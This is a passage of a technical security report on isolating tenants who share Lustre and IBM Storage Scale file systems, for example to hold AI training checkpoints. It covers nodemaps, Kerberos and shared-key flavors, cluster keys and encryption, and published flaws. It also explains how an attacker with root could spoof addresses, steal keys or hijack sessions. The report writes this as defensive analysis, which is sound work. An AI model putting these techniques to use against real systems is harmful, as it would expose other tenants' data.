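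Lustre 2.17 makes it easier to contain a compromised tenant. An administrator can ban clients by NID, which Vef and Buisson recommend where the operator cannot shut the machines down. The servers then refuse a banned client's requests even if it has already mounted the file system. Another new option blocks new mounts but leaves existing ones working. Because a ban applies to an address, an attacker with root might escape it by moving to another address in the tenant's range, so banning the whole range is safer.

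A nodemap can now also have several filesets, one primary and up to 255 others, and the administrator can make any of them read-only. An operator could store one copy of a large public dataset and share it with every tenant without letting any of them change it. With offsets, no tenant's ordinary users will match the owner of the shared files, so everyone must have permission to read them.

Administrators can also limit a tenant's root user more finely. Lustre 2.16 introduced roles that administrators can grant or withhold individually for each nodemap, such as changing file ownership, setting quotas or managing encryption. Lustre 2.17 adds more roles and lets administrators restrict which Linux administrative privileges the servers honour for each nodemap.

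The number of nodemaps used to be a further limit. According to Genome Research Limited's *Secure Lustre white paper 2.0* (2021), the vendor supported 32 per file system, while the Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, had just under 200 projects that might each need one. For sites whose tenants change often, Lustre 2.17 adds dynamic nodemaps, which can cover the machines of a single job. A dynamic nodemap inherits its parent's rules and can normally only tighten them. It exists only in the servers' memory, so when they restart, the job's machines fall back on the parent's looser rules until the operator's software recreates the dynamic nodemap.

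The Lustre Collective presents tenant-wide speed limits and a new kind of quota as work for Lustre 2.18 and later. The quota would cover a tenant's whole range of IDs, so customers could use project IDs freely.

### Why container tenants depend on the platform

A nodemap cannot separate tenants that share a node, because of the one-tenant-per-NID limit. The node mounts a tree that contains every tenant's directory, and a Kubernetes storage plug-in then bind-mounts one of those directories into each container. If containers of tenants 1 and 2 run on the same node, their requests reach the server from the same NID, and the server applies the same nodemap and offset to both. Unless the platform gives the two containers different user IDs on the host, the server also treats user 1000 in one container as the same user as user 1000 in the other.

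The node's operating system keeps containers apart by letting each one see only its own directory. Kubernetes lets a job description request a host directory unless the administrators forbid it, so an attacker could request the Lustre mount point and see the whole directory tree. A container with the host's full privileges can reach the mount directly, and so can code that escapes from a container to the host through a flaw, as in the SAP case later in this report. An attacker with root on the node can also act as any user, including tenants whose jobs never ran there.

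A Lustre nodemap can require client nodes to enforce a particular policy in SELinux, a Linux security feature that confines processes. The server refuses clients that do not report that policy. This helps against misconfigured nodes but is weak against an attacker with root, who controls the client that sends the report.

If tenants do not trust one another, it is safer to give each one whole nodes while its jobs run and to apply a nodemap to those nodes. This wastes some capacity because a small job may leave part of a node idle. Another option is to run the Lustre client inside each tenant's virtual machine or container with its own NID, but this brings back the problem of faked addresses.

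The developers are working on a third way, in which a client uses a key instead of an address to prove which tenant it belongs to. The server could then tell apart several tenants' mounts on the same node. In September 2025 Buisson described the work as in progress, and the Lustre Collective lists it among the plans for Lustre 2.18 and later. An attacker with root on a shared node could still copy the keys of every tenant with a mount there, but would have no keys for other tenants.

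## Kerberos, shared keys and cloud identity tokens on Lustre

Under Lustre's default security flavor, `null`, clients give no proof of identity. An operator can instead choose one of four Kerberos flavors or four shared-key flavors (SSK, for shared-secret key). Lustre developers are also working on a flavor called GSSIAM, which accepts identity tokens from a cloud provider.

### What each flavor protects on the wire

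A Lustre client and its servers exchange short messages, which carry requests such as "open this file" and their replies, and bulk transfers, which carry file contents. *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023) lists what the four Kerberos flavors do for each kind of traffic, and *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption* (Lustre Wiki) covers the shared-key flavors.

| Flavor | Who proves identity | Requests and replies | File contents |
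|---|---|---|---|
| `krb5n` | Machine and user | Unprotected | Plain checksum |
| `krb5a` | Machine and user | Headers signed | Plain checksum |
| `krb5i` | Machine and user | Signed | Signed |
| `krb5p` | Machine and user | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| `skn` | Machine | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| `ska` | Machine | Signed | Unprotected |
| `ski` | Machine | Signed | Signed |
| `skpi` | Machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |

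A plain checksum detects data damaged by a faulty link. But unlike a signature, it needs no key, so an attacker who alters a checkpoint in transit can compute a new checksum to match.

All eight flavors check identity when a session starts. `krb5n` and `skn` do no further checking, and the server accepts later messages because they refer to a session it has already approved. Someone who controls a switch or router between a node and the servers could therefore change a request without either end detecting it.

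An operator can set a different flavor for each direction of traffic. Diprose (2022), in *Kerberos Integration with Lustre*, shows the settings he tested at an Oxford University computing centre for biomedical research:

```
exafs.srpc.flavor.default=krb5n
exafs.srpc.flavor.default.cli2mdt=krb5p
```

The two lines above authenticate every connection except those to the management server, which hands out the file system's configuration. They encrypt only the traffic between clients and metadata servers, which includes file names and permissions. Each machine sets the security flavor for its connection to the management server when it mounts, so changing only those two lines does not protect that connection.

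Authentication also keeps out false servers. Buisson points out that without it, any machine on the network that knows the names of the management server and the file system can format a disk and join as a server. A false data server could end up storing pieces of other users' checkpoints.

### How NVIDIA connected Lustre to Active Directory

NVIDIA's customers increasingly asked for its SuperPOD clusters to work with Active Directory, the Microsoft system where most large companies keep their user accounts. Active Directory uses Kerberos, so NVIDIA decided to extend Kerberos from the login nodes, where clusters more often use it, to the compute nodes and Lustre.

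The deployment that Degremont described in 2023 has two Kerberos realms, each a domain with its own central server. The cluster's realm holds the identities of nodes and storage servers, and the company's Active Directory realm holds the identities of employees. A trust relationship lets the cluster accept users whom Active Directory has authenticated.

1. Each node proves its identity to the Lustre servers when it mounts the file system, using a key stored in a file called a keytab.
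2. John logs in, and Active Directory gives him a ticket as `john@ENTERPRISE.COM`.
3. When John opens a file, the node uses that ticket to get another one for Lustre's metadata service.
4. The metadata server checks the second ticket, translates John's name into a local account and applies the permissions of that account's UID.

The translation in step 4 needed new code. Lustre used to drop the realm from a name when it matched the server's own, and administrators had to list users from other realms by hand. The developers switched to Kerberos's standard mapping rules, which accept patterns. The patterns must be written carefully, because a rule that removed the realm from every name would give users named John at two partner companies the same UID.

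With Kerberos on, an attacker with root can no longer read user 20017's checkpoint using `su` alone. The attacker also needs that user's credentials, from a job or login session on the same node. Lustre used to look for them in `/tmp/krb5cc_20017`, a name anyone could guess, and NVIDIA changed this because it conflicted with the company's security policy. The change mainly protects against ordinary users, since root can usually read credentials wherever the node keeps them.

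Operators who use Kerberos should still squash root on the training nodes, because each node has its own `lustre_root` identity, and requests from UID 0 would use it.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA tested with one client with two 56-core Xeon processors, 2 terabytes of memory and two 400-gigabit network links. The servers were 12 DDN storage appliances with 24 metadata targets and 96 data targets. With `krb5n`, large streaming reads and writes ran at full speed. Metadata operations were 5 percent slower on average, and reading directory attributes was 23 percent slower. NVIDIA deployed only `krb5n` because it considered the other flavors too slow.

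*IO for Large Language Models and secured AI workflows* (Degremont and Dauchy, 2024) reports tests of the other flavors on a smaller version of NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer. In tests with up to 64 clients, signing or encrypting file contents cut bandwidth by up to 85 percent compared with `krb5n`, because the processors spent so much time on cryptography. Degremont and Dauchy left open whether a better implementation or different ciphers would help. Metadata operations slowed by only 4 to 10 percent, except for file removal, which slowed by up to 25 percent. They concluded that signing or encrypting metadata causes an acceptably small slowdown, which supports the combination Diprose tested at Oxford.

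These metadata figures come from tests with one or two clients. Neither test covers the start of a large job, when thousands of processes may open files at once and their nodes may also need tickets from the same central server.

The same talk explains that `krb5n` leaves bandwidth unchanged because Lustre's data servers check only the machine, when it connects. Only the metadata server checks the user. An attacker with root on a genuine node might therefore be able to request the pieces of someone else's file from the data servers without opening the file first. This would take a modified client and the internal identifiers of the pieces, so it is much harder than running `su`, but Kerberos would not necessarily stop it.

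NVIDIA also wanted individual identities for automated test jobs, which make up a large share of the work on its system. Such jobs often run under a shared account, which makes it hard to trace who did what and encourages people to leave file permissions open. NVIDIA's open-source tool Sybil instead fetches a Kerberos ticket for the person behind each job. An attacker who took over such a service could obtain tickets for many users, so the operator has to protect it about as well as the Kerberos server.

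### What broke, and what the developers repaired

The worst failure came from the size of the tickets. NVIDIA moved to FreeIPA, which combines Kerberos with a user directory, to make the link to Active Directory easier. FreeIPA's tickets then carried several thousand bytes of Active Directory authorization data and crashed Lustre.

According to Buisson, a ticket can reach 64 KiB, partly because it grows with the number of groups the user belongs to. The Lustre client could send only 1 KiB, and the server could handle no more than one page of memory, typically 4 KiB, because it relied on old code shared with Linux's NFS server. By October 2023 the developers had a fix ready that enlarged the client's buffer, and had nearly finished patches to move the server to a cache that Lustre already used for group memberships.

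NVIDIA also had to change how Lustre recovers when a server fails and another takes over. Clients must reconnect within a set time, the recovery window, or lose their sessions. Kerberos adds an extra connection attempt, and in a group of four servers a client may have to try each in turn, so in the worst case the client ran out of time. NVIDIA raised the minimum window to 500 seconds. A checkpoint waiting for the failed server may have to wait that long.

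Buisson assigned the overhaul of the Kerberos code to Lustre 2.16, which came out in November 2024. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.16.0 Changelog* lists fixes for a client crash that NVIDIA had reported and for a faulty data structure in the authentication code. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog* lists changes to the authentication code's buffer memory, a fix for servers that wrongly disconnected authenticated clients, and support for a newer Kerberos cipher. A site that uses Active Directory should still test its release with the tickets of users who belong to many groups.

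### Shared keys prove the machine

Shared keys are simpler than Kerberos because they need no central server or user tickets. Simms and Filizetti (2016) describe the setup in *Securing Lustre with Nodemap and Shared Key*. Their team at Indiana University developed it for Lustre 2.9. The administrator generates a key file for a group of machines, copies it to those machines and all the Lustre servers, and specifies its location when mounting the file system. A machine without the key gets the error "Connection refused".

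The key file contains a random secret, the name of the file system and usually the name of a nodemap. In his 2025 talk on nodemap membership, Buisson explains how the server combines the two.

1. The client reads the nodemap's name from its key file and sends a hash of the name to the server.
2. The server looks up the client's network address (NID) and finds the nodemap whose range contains it.
3. The server takes the key that belongs to this nodemap and checks the client's HMAC, which also covers the hash of the name.
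4. If the check fails, the server refuses the connection.

This blocks the address trick from the previous section. If one of tenant 2's machines takes an address in tenant 1's range, the server selects tenant 1's key, which the attacker does not have. Stealing tenant 1's key is not enough either, because the server selects a different key for machines outside tenant 1's range.

The key still authenticates only the machine, so root on one of tenant 1's nodes can use `su` to become a colleague and access their files, as under `null`.

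The key also has no expiry date in this design. Administrators can limit how long a session lasts, and in 2016 the default limit was more than 68 years. Buisson's example from 2025 uses seven days. But when a session expires, the client opens a new one with the same key, so someone who has copied the key can keep using it until the operator replaces it on every server and client.

Session renewal can also fail. Mark Roper, who tested shared keys on Lustre 2.11 in 2018, found that mounting worked when he logged in as root but failed when he used `sudo` from an ordinary account. Filizetti replied on the mailing list that something on such systems creates a new keyring, the kernel's store for keys, and Lustre then cannot read the key. He warned that the fault could return whenever a session expired. With seven-day sessions, a run as long as Beam's 21.9 days would have three expiries, so an operator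 should let a session expire in a test before relying on the feature.

Roper also measured how much full encryption with `skpi` slowed Lustre, using five clients and one data server in Amazon's cloud. Reads fell from about 506 to 95 MiB per second and writes from 188 to 89. The 81 percent loss on reads is close to the worst figure NVIDIA reported for Kerberos, though Roper's virtual machines were small and the percentages would differ on a GPU cluster.

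### Identifying a tenant by its key

The scheme above makes operators maintain address ranges as well as keys. Buisson noticed that the client already sends a hash of the nodemap's name, and proposed that the server use it to look up the nodemap and then check the HMAC with that nodemap's key. A client that sent another tenant's hash would fail the check because it has the wrong key.

In this design the administrator turns on the `gss_identification` property for the nodemap, which may then have no address ranges. Any client with the tenant's key gets the tenant's view of the file system. To add a machine, the operator installs the key on it without changing the nodemap. To remove a tenant, the operator unloads the key from the servers and deletes the nodemap.

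However, a stolen key now works from any machine that can reach the servers, whereas before the thief also needed an address in the tenant's range. The server still checks its list of banned addresses after identifying the tenant, but a thief with root can get around a ban, as before. Replacing the key is the reliable response, but it interrupts all of the tenant's clients.

Buisson also wants to make the keys easier to handle. Administrators could copy a key as plain text and save it in a `.lgss` file in the directory where the client mounts Lustre, and one client could hold keys for several tenants. That would remove much of the work of setting up a tenant, but it would also make it easier to paste a key into a chat message or leave the file readable to every user on the node.

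Buisson still had to add Kerberos support before merging the work. *Lustre 2.17 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2025) lists it on the development roadmap with both kinds of key.

### GSSIAM checks a cloud token once

Customers of a cloud provider already have identities in its identity and access management (IAM) system, which controls what each person or program may do and issues short-lived tokens as proof. GSSIAM would let Lustre accept those tokens. Wang's *Managed Lustre* describes how a client mounts the file system.

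1. The client learns from the management server that the file system requires GSSIAM.
2. A program on the client fetches a token from the cloud's identity service.
3. The client sends the token and the name of the identity to the first metadata server.
4. That server asks an external service to validate them. It then creates a session and a nodemap for this identity, and returns a handle, a reference that the client will use from then on.
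5. The client connects to the other metadata and data servers, which get the details of the session from the first one.

Later requests are not signed or encrypted. The first metadata server periodically rechecks the identity with the cloud identity service in the background, and the other servers copy the result. This keeps the load on the identity service low, but a revoked identity keeps its access until the result of the next check reaches all the servers.

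The server also ties each session to one project ID and refuses any request for a file with a different project ID, whatever UID the client sends. An attacker with root in a container can still switch to UID 20017, but if user 20017's checkpoint belongs to another project, the server will not open it.

Wang's argument for a new flavor is weaker than his design. He rejects Kerberos because of the overhead of encrypting every packet, but `krb5n` encrypts nothing, and NVIDIA lost no bandwidth with it. A better argument is that cloud customers have cloud identities but no Kerberos server, and that Kerberos by itself does not confine a user to one project.

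Inside a project, the servers still appear to rely on the client for the UID, so root on a node can act as any other user in that project. If containers from two projects run on one machine, an attacker who escapes to the host gains control of both sessions. An attacker could also copy a token and use it from another machine, since Wang describes nothing that ties a token to the node that requested it.

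Because later requests are unsigned, an attacker who can insert traffic on the path and knows the session's handle could also hijack an open connection. They could then read or overwrite any file the session can reach, without having a token. Code on an ordinary training node does not normally see other nodes' traffic, so this attacker would more likely have taken over a router or switch. The damage would be limited to the project. `krb5n` also leaves requests unprotected, while `ski` and `krb5i` sign them and would prevent the attack.

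| What the attacker does | Shared key (`ski`) | Kerberos (`krb5n`) | GSSIAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to a colleague's UID on a genuine node | Succeeds | Fails unless the colleague's ticket is on the node | Succeeds within the project |
| Takes an address from another tenant's range | Fails without that tenant's key | Fails without that machine's key | Fails without that tenant's token |
| Copies a credential and uses it elsewhere | Needs an address in the tenant's range | Needs a machine with its own key, until the ticket expires | Probably succeeds while the token is valid |
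| Inserts requests into an open connection | Fails | Possible, as that user | Possible, within the project |

Wang expects GSSIAM to arrive in Lustre 2.18. Its per-identity nodemaps build on the dynamic nodemaps that 2.17 introduced.

### How rare strong authentication is

The available evidence suggests that a small minority of Lustre systems use Kerberos or shared keys, but the developers' talks and the site reports give no count. The community survey run by OpenSFS, an organization that supports Lustre's users, would be the first place to look for one.

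Lustre's Kerberos code stayed broken for years, which is the best evidence that few large sites depended on it. If many had, they would have complained long before. *Lustre & Kerberos* (Buisson, 2015) reports that the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center ran Lustre 2.0 with Kerberos in production in 2010. By 2013, Lustre 2.4 could not start with Kerberos on, and version 2.5 crashed instantly when Buisson's team tried it. Developers repaired the feature for version 2.8, but by 2023 it needed another overhaul. Buisson then described it as "code that is not widely used", which is why bugs build up in it and nobody notices when a new Linux kernel breaks it.

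Administrators also treat strong authentication as optional. In 2025 a newcomer asked the Lustre mailing list how to make servers authenticate users before granting access. Rick (2025) suggested looking at shared keys, and possibly Kerberos, "if needed". Demand is growing, though. Buisson said in 2023 that customers were asking for strong authentication because of legal requirements and because several tenants shared their file systems.

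Distributing keys is an obstacle for sites that don't already run Kerberos, because every node and server needs its own identity and keytab. Lustre Wiki's outdated guide, *GSS / Kerberos*, offered the shortcut of using one keytab for all clients, but warned that a single compromised client would then make all of them insecure. The standard host identities that SSH and NFS use now work with Lustre too, so a site that already runs Kerberos has less to do.

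Diprose's site already used Kerberos, through FreeIPA, but still had problems. Each server had several network addresses, all of which had to resolve to the right host name. Lustre also left keys in the kernel when users logged out, and these accumulated until users reached their limit on stored keys. His team raised the limit and modified the login software to delete the keys.

Long jobs outlive their Kerberos tickets, a problem that shared keys avoid. An administrator who replied to *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI* (Burian, 2025) runs a cluster whose users need tickets to reach any of their files, though over NFS rather than Lustre. The site uses a tool called AUKS to renew the tickets and pass them to the compute nodes. Users have to log in with a password instead of an existing ticket, because the login node needs the password to obtain credentials for them. This makes the problem manageable,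 but it requires running another service that holds everyone's credentials.

The slower failover matters most at sites where a stalled file system leaves thousands of GPUs idle. The delay depends on configuration, however, and NVIDIA accepted it.

Signing and encrypting file contents can slow Lustre substantially, but authentication alone hardly does. In Buisson's 2015 tests, authentication alone (`krb5n`) had no visible effect on bandwidth, signing (`krb5i`) halved write speed and encryption (`krb5p`) cut it by 75 to 95 percent. Encrypting metadata traffic made file creation 40 to 60 percent slower, a much larger slowdown than NVIDIA later measured. The 2015 test bed was small and stored everything in memory, so the slowdown from encryption was probably more noticeable than it would be on a real cluster.

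The age of the installed software may matter as much as any of these reasons. The Kerberos overhaul is in 2.16, which is not a long-term support release (Buisson, 2025, *Lustre status and path forward*). The newcomer on the mailing list was running 2.15.7. NVIDIA used 2.14 with many additional patches and direct help from the Lustre developers. A site that stays on an older release without such help has to port the repairs itself, rely on its vendor to port them, or turn on a feature that may crash.

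## IBM Storage Scale: trust between clusters

IBM Storage Scale leaves more access checking to the client than Lustre does. Lustre's servers check every attempt to open a file, although they rely on a UID that the client supplies. Storage Scale was previously called GPFS (General Parallel File System) and then IBM Spectrum Scale, and both names still appear in its commands and documentation.

### Every node runs the file system

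A Storage Scale cluster is a group of machines that all run the same background program, or daemon, named `mmfsd`. Some of them, the NSD servers (for Network Shared Disk), connect to the disks and pass blocks of data to the others. There is no dedicated metadata server. When user 20017 opens the checkpoint shard from the earlier examples, most of the work happens on the training node:

1. The node's kernel hands the request to the Storage Scale software on the same machine.
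2. That software obtains the file's owner and permissions, along with a token, a lock that lets the node keep a copy in memory.
3. The node compares the user's UID with the owner and the permission bits.
4. If they allow the read, the node fetches the file's blocks from the NSD servers.

An attacker with root on the node controls the software that performs step 3. Operators who rent out machines therefore put each customer's nodes in a separate cluster, which IBM's *Multi-tenancy Reference Architecture* for Storage Scale 6.0 calls a tenant cluster. A central storage cluster owns the disks and file systems, and each tenant cluster mounts a file system from it over the network. The tenant's nodes then work with the files as if their own cluster owned them.

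Every node in a tenant cluster that mounts the file system must be able to open a network connection to every storage node, and every storage node must be able to open one back. Two tenant clusters do not need to reach each other, even if they mount the same file system. The operator can therefore put a firewall between tenants, but must leave each tenant connected to all the storage nodes.

### What the cluster's private key proves

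The two clusters identify each other with key pairs. According to IBM's *mmauth command*, the administrators set up the relationship as follows.

1. Each administrator runs `mmauth genkey new`, which creates a private and a public key for the whole cluster and saves them in `/var/mmfs/ssl`.
2. The administrators exchange the public keys.
3. The storage administrator registers the tenant cluster and its public key with `mmauth add`.
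4. The storage administrator runs `mmauth grant`, which allows that cluster to mount a particular file system. The grant covers reading and writing unless the administrator limits it to reading.

When a tenant node connects, it proves that it has the tenant cluster's private key. This identifies the tenant to the storage cluster, but not the node or the user. Ordinary users cannot read the key, but root can, so an attacker with root on one training node can act for the entire tenant cluster.

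After a key is stolen, the administrator can generate a new key pair, but the thief keeps access until the administrator runs `mmauth genkey commit`, because both the old and new keys work until then. The commit also disconnects any partner cluster that has not yet installed the new public key. IBM's sample output shows a 512-bit RSA key, which attackers can break cheaply. The sample is probably old, but operators of long-lived clusters should check the length of their keys.

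### The three security modes

A setting named `cipherlist` determines how much protection connections get, both inside a cluster and between clusters. IBM's *Security mode* describes three choices.

| Mode | Nodes authenticate each other | Traffic after that |
|---|---|---|
| `EMPTY` | No | Unencrypted, no integrity check |
| `AUTHONLY` | Yes, with a TLS handshake | Unencrypted, no integrity check |
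| A named cipher, such as `AES128-GCM-SHA256` | Yes, with a TLS handshake | Encrypted and checked for changes |

In `AUTHONLY` mode, the nodes use TLS only for the handshake, then close the TLS connection and communicate without encryption. The protection resembles that of Lustre's `krb5n`, except that Storage Scale authenticates only the cluster.

`AUTHONLY` replaced `EMPTY` as the default in version 4.2, but a cluster that began on an older version may still use `EMPTY`. The upgrade command fails when it finds `EMPTY` unless an administrator adds an option that accepts the old setting. The command `mmlsconfig cipherlist` shows which mode a cluster uses. An administrator can switch from `EMPTY` to a safer mode without stopping the daemon.

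The storage administrator can also set the mode separately for each partner cluster with the `-l` option of `mmauth`. An operator could encrypt the connections to tenants and leave the storage cluster's internal traffic in `AUTHONLY`. As on Lustre, encryption does not stop an attacker who has root on a genuine node.

### Remapping the remote root account

Storage Scale expects a user to have the same UID on every node. In different clusters, the same UID may belong to different people, which is the problem that led Lustre's developers to build nodemaps. IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system* describes an optional remedy called UID remapping, in which helper programs supplied by the site translate the UIDs. The administrator of the remote cluster decides whether to use it, and IBM calls it a convenience feature.

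Remapping root, Storage Scale's version of root squash, is a separate option that IBM does call a security feature. The storage administrator adds `-r uid:gid` to the `mmauth grant` command, and requests from root on the remote cluster then run under that UID and GID. The option is off by default, so a remote cluster's root has root's powers on the file system. The commands in IBM's step-by-step setup for multi-tenancy do not set a cipher. They also do not turn on root remapping, so a provider who copies them leaves every tenant's root account with UID 0.

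Remapping also has the usual weakness of root squash, because root can switch to another user's UID. Raimbach (2014), in *Multicluster UID Mapping*, described this problem at Oxford University, where untrusted users sometimes had root on a remote cluster. He wanted to remap every remote UID except a few that he trusted, but the `-r` option covers only root. UID remapping would not help him much, since the remote cluster's administrators control it.

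It is also unclear where the remapping happens. IBM's documentation says that the storage administrator enables it and that it "will be enforced on remote nodes". If the remote node's own daemon replaces UID 0, an attacker who modifies that daemon could skip the replacement. Remapping would still stop an attacker who has root but uses the standard software.

### The question from NASA

In August 2017 Aaron Knister, who worked at NASA's Center for Climate Simulation, asked on the GPFS user group's mailing list which side enforces the limits on a remote cluster. In his example, cluster A exports a file system read-only to cluster B. He asked whether the security depended on cluster B's daemon working correctly. He also asked whether someone with the credentials from a compromised node in B could send any read or write command to A's disk servers, and whether those servers would check it.

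The product team's reply in *multicluster security* (IBM Spectrum Scale, 2017) confirmed most of the questioner's suspicions. The team said that nodes in cluster B can only mount the file system read-only, but that for individual requests "the only checking being done" is the TLS authentication. This should keep out users without root, who cannot read the private key. A root user in cluster B has the key and might be able to craft requests that bypass the checks in the file system software.

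The team said only that such an attack might be possible, and neither the team nor Knister demonstrated one. It would take considerable skill, because the attacker would have to imitate the daemon's private protocol or modify the daemon. But an attacker who succeeded could write to a dataset that the storage administrator had exported as read-only, and so change what another team's model learns.

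Aaron Knister also noted that the problem is worse if a cluster's nodes attach directly to the disks, because root can then copy or overwrite the raw disk without sending a request to a server. In his answer to IBM, Knister (2017) wished for a client access model closer to parallel network-attached storage, in which clients use a standard protocol such as parallel NFS and do not join the file system's own cluster.

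IBM does not appear to have announced a change since the 2017 answer. Its architecture for Storage Scale 6.0 still requires the storage cluster's root administrator to fully trust each tenant's root administrator where tenants share a file system. IBM gives this warning about one feature, fileset access control, and does not describe how its servers now check individual requests. Some details of the 2017 answer may therefore be out of date, but the practical advice for a provider remains the same.

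A provider that cannot trust a customer's root account can share files through Storage Scale's protocol nodes instead of connecting the customer's cluster to its own. These nodes export files over NFS, SMB (the Windows file-sharing protocol) or S3, and IBM lists them as a way to limit each tenant's access. If the storage cluster runs them, the customer's machines never hold a cluster key or run the Storage Scale daemon. However, those machines lose direct parallel access to the disk servers, which is the main reason to buy such a system, and an NFS export without Kerberos still accepts the UIDs the client sends.

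### One file system or one fileset per tenant

IBM's architecture offers two ways to divide the storage. In the first, each tenant gets its own file system on its own disks. In the second, tenants share one file system, and each gets a fileset, a directory tree that the administrator can manage as a unit.

| | One file system per tenant | One fileset per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in Storage Scale 6.0 | 256 file systems in a storage cluster | 31 tenant clusters per file system |
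| What keeps other tenants out | The right to mount the file system | Remote fileset access control |
| Capacity | The tenant's own disks | A quota |
| Changing the capacity | Adding or removing disks | Changing the quota |
| IBM's rating of the isolation | Strict | Lower, for both security and failures |
| Encryption key | One per tenant | One per tenant |

IBM recommends filesets for hundreds or thousands of tenants, but with the current limit of 31 per file system, a provider with 1,000 tenants would need at least 33 shared file systems. IBM plans to raise the limit towards 3,000, the number of independent filesets that a file system can currently hold.

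Remote fileset access control, which IBM shortens to RFAC, makes the second model possible. IBM delivered it in release 5.1.4, according to the IBM Ideas Portal, where customers request features. For a tenant named `tenant1` the storage administrator runs:

```
mmauth grant tenant1.cluster -f gpfs0 --fileset root,tenant1
```

The tenant's nodes then see only the top of the file system and `tenant1`. The list must include the root fileset, so every tenant can see whatever is stored there, and IBM tells providers to leave it empty. If an administrator links a tenant's fileset below another, the tenant also needs access to the upper one.

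Storage Scale's fileset access control resembles the fileset restriction in a Lustre nodemap, but Lustre enforces its restriction on the servers. *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants*, a practitioner's guide, explains that Storage Scale implements the control on the client, so a rogue client could override it. IBM says the feature "does not offer a hard security boundary".

Whether the first model offers such a boundary is less clear than IBM's table of recommendations suggests. IBM promises "strict security isolation" between tenants with separate file systems, but those file systems still belong to one storage cluster, and a tenant node connects to the same daemons with the same kind of key. If the servers check only that key on each request, as the product team wrote in 2017, root in one tenant cluster might also reach blocks of a file system that the cluster has no right to mount.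 The team was answering Knister's question about a read-only export, so its answer does not settle this case. A provider should get a written answer from IBM before it relies on separate file systems to contain hostile customers.

IBM acknowledged in *IJ55119* (2025) that a bug let a tenant open a fileset even after an administrator had removed it from the tenant's list with the newer `scalectl` command. The administrator would have had no reason to suspect this without testing access from the tenant's side. IBM fixed the bug in release 5.2.3.1 and advised customers on the affected release to use `mmauth` for such changes.

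Storage Scale can cap each tenant's bandwidth, but it counts direct I/O operations, which bypass the memory cache, without limiting them. A tenant whose checkpoint writer uses direct I/O could therefore slow down the others.

### Separate keys for each tenant

IBM mainly addresses the weakness of fileset access control with encryption. Each tenant has its own key, stored on a key server such as IBM's Guardium Key Lifecycle Manager. The provider installs a policy rule that encrypts everything in a tenant's fileset or file system with that tenant's key. The tenant's nodes fetch the key from the server to read and write files. A node that obtains another tenant's blocks cannot decrypt them without that tenant's key, whichever access check it bypassed.

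The practitioner's guide includes a test of this. The tester created filesets for two tenants, each with its own key, then simulated an administrator's mistake by granting the second tenant's cluster access to both filesets. From that cluster, an ordinary client could list the first tenant's directory and a file in it, with owner, size and date. The file's permissions allowed anyone to read it, but the attempt failed with "Operation not permitted" because the cluster lacked the key. A client that forged its requests would lack the key too, so it should also be unable to read the file.

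The author cautions that IBM may not support a cluster that mounts a file system without access to all of the file system's keys, and that Storage Scale's health monitor will warn about the missing ones. IBM now prescribes this arrangement for tenants in its architecture, which should remove the doubt about support in Storage Scale 6.0.

Encryption leaves several things open:

- Storage Scale does not encrypt metadata. A tenant who got around fileset access control could still see file names, owners, sizes and dates. For a training run, these may reveal how large the model is, how often the team saves it and which datasets it uses.
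- A tenant without the key might still be able to delete or overwrite files, since secrecy does not prevent writing. The victim would lose a checkpoint, though the attacker could not plant chosen contents without the key.
- Every node in the tenant's cluster can obtain the key, so encryption does not protect the tenant's users from one another.
- The storage cluster has access to the keys of all tenants. IBM states that encryption cannot protect against deliberate malicious acts by a storage administrator who has them.

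A company that rents Storage Scale to hold its model weights can run its own key server, but in IBM's reference setup the provider's cluster still gets the key. The provider also performs jobs such as replacing keys and restoring a tenant's files from snapshots. When tenants are separated by filesets, a single audit log records who opened which file for all of them, and only the provider can read it. A customer who suspects the provider's staff therefore has to ask the provider for the evidence. To protect its checkpoints from the provider, a customer has to encrypt them before they reach Storage Scale.

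Separate keys give the provider a reliable way to erase data. Once it has deleted every copy of a departing tenant's key, nobody can recover the files, even from old disks. Tenants also need the keys to read their files, so they lose access when the key server is unavailable, and IBM strongly recommends a backup server.

In a 2023 request, *REST API should support managing fileset access control for remote mounts*, a customer wanted to combine keys and fileset access control for groups who take turns on the same compute cluster. The cluster would restart whenever the group changed, so that the operator could switch both the filesets and the keys. The aim was to hide each group's files from the others, "even for root". The restart removes the old key from memory, but a group that had root could have left software on the disk for the next group to run, so the operator should also reinstall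 the nodes between groups.

### Administration inside a cluster

Trust is broader inside a single cluster than between clusters. According to IBM's documentation on remote root login, Storage Scale requires every administration node to be able to run commands on every other node without a password, and most of those commands need root. The simplest setup lets root log in to all nodes over SSH. With that setup, an attacker who gets root on an administration node has root on the whole cluster. If training nodes and disk servers are in one cluster, that includes the servers that hold everyone's data.

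Sudo wrappers reduce this exposure. The administration node logs in to the other node under an ordinary account, and `sudo`, a program that runs permitted commands as root, executes the command there. IBM (2020) wrote in a blog post that sites can then disable root logins over SSH and log every command. It also said that the wrappers do not entirely prevent a user from gaining more privileges, so sites need to control and audit changes to the `sudo` rules. The ordinary account still needs no password to log in, so an attacker with root on an administration node can run the permitted commands on all the other nodes. The wrappers also do not work with Windows nodes or IBM's installation toolkit.

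In newer releases, administrators can use the `scalectl` tool to send commands over HTTPS to a native REST interface. This requires neither SSH nor root access, and roles can limit a person to one file system or fileset. A provider could eventually let customers manage their own quotas without giving them accounts on the storage cluster. In Storage Scale 6.0, roles cover only some features, so the provider still does most administrative tasks at customers' request.

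IBM notes that some security fixes require new software on both the storage cluster and all the tenant clusters. The provider does not administer the tenant clusters, so it depends on tenants to install their updates. A tenant that delays an update can leave the problem unfixed on its side, and the two sides must run versions no more than one release apart.

### Flaws published in 2025 and 2026

An attacker could have exploited several recent flaws in the management interfaces without forging file requests. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 11 August describes a fixed token in the source code of the graphical management interface, which used it to authenticate between nodes and to the REST API (CVE-2026-13460). Every installation had the same token, so anyone who extracted it from one copy of the software could use it against others. IBM scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10, judging that an attacker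 with network access and no account could read confidential information but not change it. A second flaw exposed the administrator's password in a log file (CVE-2026-19483, scored 7.1). IBM fixed both in releases 5.2.3.9 and 6.0.1.1 and offered no workaround.

stack.watch's *IBM Storage Scale*, a list compiled from CVE records, includes four more from 2026:

- CVE-2026-14469 let a logged-in attacker reach and change filesets outside their control, because of faulty authorization.
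- CVE-2026-76052 let an attacker use an undocumented flag to reach part of the REST API without authentication.
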